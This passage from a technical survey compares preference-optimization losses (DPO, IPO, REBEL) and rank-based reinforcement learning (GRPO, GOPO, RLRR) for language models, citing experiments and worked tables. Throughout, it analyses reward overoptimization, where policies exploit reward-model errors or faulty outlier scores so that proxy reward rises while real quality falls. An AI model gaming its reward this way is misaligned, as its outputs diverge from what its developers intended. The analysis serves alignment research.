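A finite gap between two responses does not limit how far the whole policy moves, either. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample with three possible responses, two of which are in the data. IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but not their total, which could be 90 percent or 1 percent, with the rest going to the third response. If the reference policy never gives the third response, the KL divergence is infinite even when IPO's loss is at its minimum.

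### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, is the largest of these studies of overoptimization. It trained models on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from the OpenAI summarization dataset, in which people had marked the better summary. No reward model ranked the pairs, so any decline must have a cause other than a reward model's ordering errors.

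They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, so each value sets a different KL budget. Every run made one pass over the data. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 points.

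For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL increased. With large KL budgets, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. Training on every available pair can therefore produce a worse model than stopping early.

DPO and SLiC behaved much alike. IPO reached a lower KL at the same β and overoptimized less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO models showed little or no decline. This supports the argument for a finite target, although SLiC's loss also stops widening the gap once it reaches a margin, and SLiC did no better than DPO. IPO may have done better because only its loss shrinks a gap that exceeds the target. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference than the larger models did and declined almost immediately.

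The group fitted the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues to these results, replacing gold reward with the win rate as judged by GPT-4. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about as well, and it has the same shape as the 2022 curve for best-of-n. The fits therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't show that training on pairs overoptimizes more like PPO than like best-of-n.

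Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because many different policies can fit the same preference pairs equally well. In their smallest example, y_1 is preferred to y_2 in one pair, y_2 is preferred to y_1 in another, and a third response, y_3, never appears in the data. A policy that splits its answers evenly between y_1 and y_2 minimizes DPO's loss, but so does one that always gives y_3. To test this in training, they built a small decision tree and trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths. Under all three losses, substantial probability moved to paths outside the data. Results also varied considerably between repeated runs, as expected if many solutions fit equally well.

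This mechanism differs from the one in RAFT or PPO, where the policy generates a bad response and a reward model scores it too highly. Here, the loss lowers the probability of the rejected responses, and the freed probability can go to responses that appear in none of the pairs and are never scored.

The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs had almost no relation to its win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. A fall in the probability of preferred responses did not reliably indicate overoptimization either, since win rates first improved as that probability fell and declined only later.

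Length accounted for part of the problem. The smaller models' preferences depended more on summary length. But adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training didn't stop it from overoptimizing, and may have made the overoptimization worse. DPO and SLiC also showed a rise and fall with Google's Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF.

Labeling pairs with a reward model also introduces ordering errors. In the RSO experiments, Liu and colleagues saw signs that the policy exploited these errors when they trained it with a margin loss and no reference model. The next table compares that loss with the DPO loss on TL;DR, using RSO's pairs for both.

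| Loss | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model | PaLM 2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, no reference model | 93.4% | 84.4% | 69.3% |
| DPO | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% |

The margin loss scored slightly higher on both the proxy and the gold reward model, but slightly lower with the judge. The two reward models may agree because both were trained on the same human comparisons, as in the RAFT experiment with weak proxies.

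### Choosing the pair

With more samples per prompt, the highest-scored response gets better and the lowest-scored one gets worse. Xiao and colleagues tested whether this wider contrast helps by increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO, using the reward model ArmoRM to choose the pairs, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

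Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one did not scale. The base Llama model's results fluctuated, the instruction-tuned Llama and base Mistral models got worse, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly before declining.

To find the cause, the group picked seven responses from each set of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. Policies usually did best when the loser was the response two standard deviations below average, not the lowest-scoring one. With that loser, results improved as the winner's score rose.

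Pairing a response that scored two standard deviations above average with one that scored two below gave the instruction-tuned Llama model a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 percent, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the losing response was instead one standard deviation above average, the win rate was 34.6 percent. Noise in the scores may contribute to the lower rate. If a quarter of the variance in scores is random noise and everything is normally distributed, two responses whose scores are one standard deviation apart are in the wrong order about 11 percent of the time. For responses four standard deviations apart, this happens less than once in a million pairs.

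DPO's training loss was lowest on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses, so the policy could easily tell those responses apart, and noise cannot explain why the lowest-scored response works poorly as the rejected one. The group suspects overfitting. A plausible reason is that the worst of 200 samples is obviously bad, and a policy can widen the gap between the two responses by making such text less probable while learning little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

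Their remedy is to take the winner from all n samples but the loser from only five. With this change, increasing n from 5 to 200 improved all four models, except that the instruction-tuned Llama model's performance dropped slightly after 100 samples. The table gives the DPO results for this Llama model with up to 400 samples. The first row comes from the SimPO developers' training run, so it is not an exact baseline.

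| Winner and loser | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest of 5 | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Highest and lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Highest of 400, lowest of 5 | 49.1% | 37.3% |

Changing only the losing response recovered 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the decline came from the bottom of the ranking rather than, as in best-of-n, from responses that the reward model wrongly placed first. Yet with 80 times as many samples, the score was only about 1 point higher than the published five-sample result.

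Selecting responses by standard deviation depends on the size of the scores, because stretching them moves the average and changes which response lies closest to each point. Taking the highest of n and the lowest of five depends only on order. Xiao and colleagues treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below average, but on a bell curve its expected position is only 1.16 standard deviations below. The exact position therefore probably matters less than avoiding both the extreme bottom and losers nearly as good as the winner.

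In MINT, Tu and colleagues instead avoid near-ties by discarding any turn whose winner and loser differ by less than a set margin in their weaker score. The DPO loss still uses only the ranking, but the filter depends on the size of the scores, so halving every score would remove some prompts from training.

### Putting the score gap back

Some losses use the size of the gap between two responses as well as which one ranks higher. A margin loss can do this with a small change. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the margin can depend on the difference in score or rank between the two responses instead of being constant.

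Three methods from 2024 apply the idea to DPO. Write Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's.

- DPO with an offset uses −log σ(h − f(Δ)), where f is an increasing function. Pairs with a larger score gap must reach a larger h before the push fades, but the loss still has no upper target.
- REBEL uses (h − Δ)², so the policy's gap should match the score gap. It repeats the process with new samples and measures h against the policy from the previous round.
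- Reward-aware preference optimization, which Nvidia used for its Nemotron-4 340B model, penalizes the distance between h and a multiple of Δ.

With β = 0.1 and accurate leap-year scores, REBEL targets a gap of 10 nats between A and B but only 2 between B and C. The best policy under PPO's objective has these same gaps, because REBEL's loss restores the scores that DPO's derivation removed.

REBEL then depends on the scores being right. Stretching them as in the first leap-year table raises the target gap between A and B from 10 nats to 47. If a fault gives D, a wrong answer, a score of 300, REBEL's target becomes a gap of nearly 3,000 nats in favor of D over A. IPO would also train the policy to favor D, but only by 10 nats.

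Existing comparisons give limited support for restoring the score gap. Label gaps helped in the LiPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, but score gaps made little difference to PRO as long as it kept its SFT term. Neither group measured how gold reward changes under prolonged training. Separating the benefit of the score gap from the benefit of having any finite target would require comparing REBEL with IPO on the same pairs at equal proxy reward.

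## GOPO and other reinforcement learning that replaces scores with ranks

Another way to use rankings is to keep an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and change only the numbers it receives. Several methods from 2026 do this with GRPO, replacing each response's score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the developers of these methods trust the order of the scores more than their scale, much as Dong and colleagues did with RAFT. How much this can help depends on how much of the scale GRPO uses.

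### What GRPO already ignores

GRPO samples G responses to a prompt, gets scores r_1 to r_G from the reward model, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the group's scores. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also clips its updates, as RAFT++ does, and adds a KL penalty.

Suppose the reward model returns a × r_i + b instead of r_i, where a is positive. The mean becomes a × m + b and the standard deviation a × s, so the advantage is

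(a × r_i + b − a × m − b) / (a × s) = (r_i − m) / s,

exactly as before. The constants a and b can even differ from prompt to prompt. GRPO is therefore immune to prompt offsets, and also to scores whose gaps are all too large by the same factor. PPO is not immune to such a change of scale.

With only two responses, GRPO uses only their ranks, because the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the gap between the scores. In larger groups, GRPO also limits the effect of an extreme score, including a faulty one. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, and a response reaches that limit only when the other seven scores are equal.

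Ranks can therefore add protection only against distortions that stretch some gaps between scores more than others, including outliers. Such distortions change GRPO's updates. In the leap-year example, answers A, B, C and D get advantages of 1.20, 0.28, 0.09 and −1.57 with the accurate scores, and 1.63, −0.18, −0.37 and −1.09 with the stretched ones.

### GOPO's evenly spaced advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones. The method, group ordinal policy optimization, gives the top-ranked response 2 and the bottom one −2, and places the rest between them at equal distances:

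A_i = 2 − 4 × (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1).

The advantage of response i equals four times the share of the other responses it outscores, minus two. GOPO therefore rewards a response for how often it outscores the policy's other responses, regardless of the margin. As the group grows, the advantage approaches 4F(y) − 2, where F(y) is the response's score quantile.

The four leap-year answers get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 with either set of scores, so stretching the scores no longer matters. However, GOPO always trains the model to make the bottom half of a group less likely. C is correct and nearly as good as B, but it gets −0.67 even when the scores are accurate.

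The next table shows two invented groups of eight responses. In the near-tie group, one response scores 5 and the other seven score about 1. In the outlier group, a faulty response scores 30 and the other seven differ by amounts that reflect their real quality. GOPO assigns the same advantages in both groups.

| Rank | Near-tie group: score | GRPO | Outlier group: score | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
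| 1 | 5.00 | 2.65 | 30.0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.03 | −0.36 | 3.0 | −0.22 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.02 | −0.36 | 2.5 | −0.27 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.37 | 2.0 | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 1.5 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0.99 | −0.39 | 1.0 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.43 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.40 | 0.0 | −0.53 | −2.00 |

In the near-tie group, GRPO raises the one good response and lowers the other seven almost equally, with advantages of about −0.38 each. GOPO gives those seven advantages ranging from 1.43 to −2, although noise probably decided their order. If the order is pure chance, each of the seven averages −0.29 over many such groups. The good response gets 2 under GOPO and 2.65 under GRPO, so this average is in the same proportion to the good response's advantage as in GRPO. The noise therefore does not bias the direction of training, but it makes up two thirds of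 the group's squared advantages and averages out only over many prompts.

Ranks do better in the outlier group. GRPO lowers all seven sound responses because the faulty score has pulled the mean above them, while GOPO still raises the best of the seven by 1.43. But both methods push hardest toward the faulty response, which is the main damage.

When all eight scores are nearly equal, GRPO has the same weakness as rank-based methods, because dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation makes noise look as large as a real difference.

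*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses how much GRPO itself depends on ranking the responses in a group correctly, because a wrong ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction. But when two responses with nearly equal scores swap places, their advantages hardly change under GRPO, while under GOPO with eight responses, each advantage changes by 0.57.

### The GOPO experiments

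Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), general chat (UltraChat) and following instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the rewards, except for the smallest model on UltraChat, which was trained with a Llama-based reward model. GRPO and GOPO used the same learning rate.

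GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods at the same training step, in random order. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won the most criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's lowest and highest win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the average in brackets.

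| Model | TL;DR | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 to 0.62 (0.55) | 0.47 to 0.57 (0.51) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46 to 0.60 (0.53) | 0.47 to 0.60 (0.53) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 to 0.61 (0.57) | 0.46 to 0.59 (0.53) |

GOPO's advantage is clear for the largest model on TL;DR, where it won more than half of the comparisons at every checkpoint. Its advantage is slight on UltraChat, where its win rate with the 8-billion-parameter model fell below 0.5 in five of 24 cells.

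GOPO also achieved higher proxy reward than GRPO throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. IFEval tests instruction following by using a program to check constraints such as a ban on commas. On this benchmark, the best GOPO checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoints and came earlier in training. This is useful evidence because no learned model judged the responses.

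The most important comparison for overoptimization is between GOPO and GRPO at equal proxy reward. In five of the experiments, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the finished GRPO policy with the GOPO checkpoint that matched its validation reward. GOPO's win rates were 0.50, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.53. GOPO reached that reward sooner, but its responses were little or no better than GRPO's.

GOPO's lead seems to have been temporary in one experiment. With the 4-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, its win rate averaged 0.56 over the first 40% of training and 0.50 over the last 30%. Its leads with the other two models on TL;DR did not fade this way.

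### Larger advantages as an explanation

Choi and colleagues credit the improvement to the match between ranks and what reward models learn. Their own analysis supplies a competing explanation. GRPO's squared advantages always average 1 within a group, because it divides by the standard deviation. GOPO's average

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Its advantages are therefore typically 1.31 times as large. The difference is greatest in small groups. With two responses, both methods use nothing but the order, yet GOPO's advantages are exactly twice GRPO's.

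The GOPO paper proves that the random part of the policy's gradient grows with the average squared advantage, and links this to KL, which rose faster under GOPO on TL;DR. The stopping rule adds to the problem, because the researchers set a KL budget from 500 steps with the smallest model and stopped the larger models once GOPO had reached it. At any step, the GRPO policy had therefore moved less far from the reference policy than the GOPO policy had.

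Removing the difference in size shows how similar the two methods are in ordinary groups. The next table uses eight scores with the average spacing of eight draws from a bell curve. The lower four responses have the same advantages as the upper four, but with a minus sign.

| Rank | GRPO | GOPO | GOPO divided by 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
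| 4 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The first and last columns have a correlation of 0.995. If reward-model scores usually look like this, replacing them with ranks mainly changes the size of the update, and any other benefit has to come from groups with skewed scores.

The size of the advantages may not be the whole explanation. If their only effect were to speed up training by a factor of 1.31, they would save about a quarter of the steps, not half. Optimizers such as Adam also cancel most of a constant factor, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. But larger advantages also reduce the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward by 24 percent, and a weaker penalty lets the proxy reward rise higher.

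Choi and colleagues don't report the obvious controls, which would be to multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.31 or to compare GOPO and GRPO at equal KL. They plot KL, but without matching measurements of quality. They also don't report how gold reward changes over a long run. GPT-5's win rates don't show this, because they compare the two methods at the same step and would have stayed near 0.5 if both policies had started to get worse together.

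The GOPO paper also argues that GOPO is more robust when groups are large. Assuming that no response contributes a gradient longer than C per unit of advantage, it bounds GOPO's gradient by 2C, while its bound for GRPO grows with the square root of log G, where G is the group size. But the GRPO bound is loose. When squared advantages average 1, the absolute advantages average at most 1, so GRPO's gradient cannot exceed C for any group size, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer ranks.

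### RLRR: ranks inside GRPO's own formula

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, introduced a method that comes closer to the missing control. RLRR (reinforcement learning with relative rewards) turns the rank of each response into a new score,

(G − rank) / (G − 1),

which runs from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. It then puts these scores through GRPO's formula. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the result for a group of eight is the last column of the table above: GOPO's spacing at GRPO's size.

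Niu and colleagues motivate the method with outliers. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls when the gap between two scores widens, so nothing stops a reward model's scores from growing. One extreme score then shifts the group's mean and squeezes the other advantages together, as the outlier group shows. Niu and colleagues also prove that the variance of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, but this bound matters less than it seems because standard GRPO resets the variance to 1 anyway.

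They tested this version on open-ended writing with Qwen3-1.7B. The scores below come from WritingBench, whose own critic model judges the texts.

| Reward model | Training on scores | Training on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, 8B | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking reward model | not applicable | 81.33 |

With the same reward model, using ranks instead of scores added 0.8 and 1.6 points. Ranks helped both models in all six areas of writing, though the smallest gain was only 0.13 points. If these runs kept GRPO's usual division, larger advantages cannot explain the gain, so this is better evidence for ranks than the GOPO results are. The effect is still small, and it is based on one automatic judge.

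Changing the reward model made a much larger difference. The ranking reward model reads four responses together and outputs their order without scoring each one. Training on its rankings gave a result 6.6 points above the best of the others. Using a reward model that orders responses better seems to help several times as much as changing how training uses the order, at least if the critic model's judgments are reliable.

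### Ranks as tie-breakers in maths

On maths problems, Niu and colleagues used ranks for another purpose. GRPO ignores prompts on which a program marks every answer right or every answer wrong, and as their policy improved, the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40 percent. RLRR adds a small bonus to the program's mark:

mark + 0.1 × tanh(G / rank − 1),

where tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. In a group of eight correct answers, the top one scores 1.10 and the bottom one 1.00. The ranking puts correct answers above wrong ones and then favors shorter correct answers, in steps of 2,048 tokens. The reward model only orders answers of similar length.

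Dividing by the standard deviation would turn even these tiny differences into full-size advantages and make some correct answers less likely. A further rule prevents this by keeping a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above 0.001. In the group of eight correct answers, training therefore makes the top four more likely and leaves the rest almost unchanged, which is close to what RAFT does with its selected responses.

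An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.9 percent on eight maths benchmarks when trained with this method and 62.9 percent when trained with GRPO. It also used about 5,000 tokens per answer, compared with 6,600 under GRPO, as expected from a ranking that favors short answers. Two checks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that the quality of the ranking contributed little to such gains.

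One experiment varied the number of answers per prompt. RLRR led GRPO by 0.4 points with four answers and by 1.0 with eight, but both scored 55.4 percent with 16. Larger groups of answers more often contain both right and wrong ones, so fewer prompts provide no training signal under GRPO, and tie-breaking helps less.

In the other test, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each set. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3 percent for GRPO, 37.5 percent with the shuffled ranking and 38.0 percent with the real one, so the shuffled ranking produced 1.2 of the 1.7 points gained. They attribute this to the firm separation of correct answers from wrong ones, but GRPO already rewards only correct answers. The limits on advantages may be a better explanation, because they let the policy keep learning from groups in which every answer is correct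 without making any of those answers less likely.

Ranks also helped RLOO, raising its average on five maths benchmarks from 36.1 to 37.1 percent. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so ranks give it protection against changes of scale that GRPO already has.

Developers of ordinal methods often also claim more stable training. *ODRPO* (2026) splits the discrete ratings of a language-model judge into ordered parts before using them as rewards. In its experiments training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such ratings, ordinary GRPO's reward crashed about 60% of the way through the data, while the ordinal versions kept improving and reached an average rating of up to 8.53. These ratings came from the same judge that supplied the rewards, so they are proxy reward. A crash in proxy reward is a failure to optimize, and preventing it does not protect against overoptimization, in which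 proxy reward keeps rising.

### Learning from the best stored attempts

GRPO, GOPO and RLRR all need several responses to the same prompt. These are hard to collect when a model acts on a live system, because one attempt changes the starting point for the next. *Follow the Winners* avoids this problem by comparing attempts at different tasks. It adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimization technique from the 1990s that draws samples, keeps the best fraction, fits the sampling distribution to that fraction and repeats.

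The language-model version stores recent attempts in a buffer of several thousand. It draws C of them at random, keeps the K with the highest total reward and trains the policy to raise their probability, with a KL penalty. If K is 1 and the buffer is large, an attempt at score quantile u gets a weight of C × u^(C−1), the same as under best-of-C. RAFT is the special case in which each draw contains all the responses to one prompt and the buffer is emptied before each new prompt.

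The update depends only on the order of the rewards, but it ranks attempts from different tasks together. Adding a constant to one task's rewards can therefore change which attempts rank higher, as in pooled selection. The method suits rewards that mean the same thing on every task, such as success or failure.

*Follow the Winners* also works out what ranking does when the same action can lead to different returns. Suppose an action's true average return is μ and its returns have a standard deviation of σ, while returns in the buffer average μ_0 with a standard deviation of σ_0. If all returns are normally distributed, keeping the better of two attempts treats the action as if its average were

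μ_0 + (μ − μ_0) × σ_0 / √(σ_0² + σ²).

Noise moves every action's apparent value toward the average. When σ equals σ_0, an action keeps 71 percent of its lead over the buffer, and when σ is three times σ_0, it keeps 32 percent. With stricter filters, noise moves the apparent value toward a threshold above the average, so a noisy, mediocre action can look better than it is. Methods that average returns don't have this bias.

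Simple simulations showed both sides of this trade-off. In one, the best action returned 10 on average, and a distracting action averaged 0 but varied widely. With a standard deviation of 50, the distracting action returns more than 10 in 42 percent of draws, so ranks barely separate the two. As the spread grew, the ranking methods came to choose almost at random, while GRPO still found the best action if the learning rate was lowered to match. In another simulation, the returns had such heavy tails that GRPO became unstable, but the ranking methods stayed stable. The derivation treats GRPO as subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so some of that instability may not carry over to the standard algorithm.

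On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, keeping one or two of five attempts worked about as well as GRPO and PPO. When three were kept, training collapsed after the success rate peaked at around 40 percent. The cause is the ties that success-or-failure rewards create. If 40 percent of stored attempts succeed, a draw of five contains fewer than three successes 68 percent of the time, and failures fill the remaining places. About 37 percent of the training examples are then failures, compared with 8 percent when the method keeps only the best attempt. The selected attempts are still better than the buffer as a whole, so selection should in principle keep helping. *Follow the Winners* attributes the collapse to the small size of the draws and expects larger batches and buffers to reduce it.

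The method also did well at answering questions with a search tool. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the best of four stored attempts gave the exact answer 35.5 percent of the time. Published results for the same task were 33.6 percent with GRPO and 32.5 percent with PPO, though other researchers had trained those models. A program checked the outcome in both tasks, so neither shows how the method would perform with a reward model that a policy can exploit.

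### Keeping the order and reshaping the gaps

Advantages based on the order of scores don't have to be equally spaced. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the order of the scores but widened some gaps and narrowed others. They were training small student models to imitate a large teacher model, and could see only the teacher's text. In this setting, a critic learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and GRPO trains the student on the critic's scores for eight of the student's responses.

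The critic isn't trained to order the student's responses among themselves. For a given mean score, its loss is even lowest when they all score the same. If the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses score 0 each, the average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13. If the student responses score 1 and −1 instead, their mean is the same but the loss rises to 0.18. Under the existing method, about 8.5 percent of groups had a spread below 15 percent of the overall spread of scores.

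Near-ties were common at the top of the ranking too. In 17 percent of groups, the two highest advantages differed by 0.1 or less, whereas GOPO would set them 0.57 apart. Adding 10 percent noise changed which response came first in about a fifth of groups. Cui and colleagues prove that the order is certain to stay the same only if the smallest gap is more than twice the largest possible error.

Their remedy has two parts. While training the critic, they add a small penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. Before computing advantages, they standardize the scores and raise their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs. GRPO then standardizes the results again. The power shrinks small differences between scores near the group's average and widens differences between scores far from it. With the accurate leap-year scores, the difference between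 B and C shrinks from 0.18 to 0.10, while the advantages of A and D hardly change.

Cui and colleagues compared this rule with ranks, an idea they credit to GOPO. They distilled GPT-5's chat model into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and a larger Qwen model rated the student's answers to held-out prompts.

| Scores passed to GRPO | Rating on the main test set |
|---|---|
| Calibrated critic, no reshaping | 46.40 |
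| Calibrated critic, ranks | 46.69 |
| Calibrated critic, power of 1.5 | 47.36 |

The student scored 41.93 before training, and the teacher scored 51.21. Training with ranks improved the result by 0.3 points over training with the unreshaped scores, and training with the power rule improved it by 1.0. On the other test sets, the power rule's result was 0.8 points higher than that of ranks. GRPO standardizes the scores after any reshaping, so a difference in the size of the advantages does not explain the result.

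The critic's penalty already pulls the scores toward a spacing that depends only on rank, so the comparison does not simply test order against size. If the critic matched that spacing perfectly, the gaps between its scores would contain no information beyond the order, and the power rule, like equal spacing, would give each rank a fixed advantage. In a group of eight, the top four advantages would be 1.81, 0.79, 0.32 and 0.06, compared with 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 under equal spacing. Some of the gain may therefore come from putting more weight on the best and worst responses and less on the middle, which a purely rank-based method could also do.
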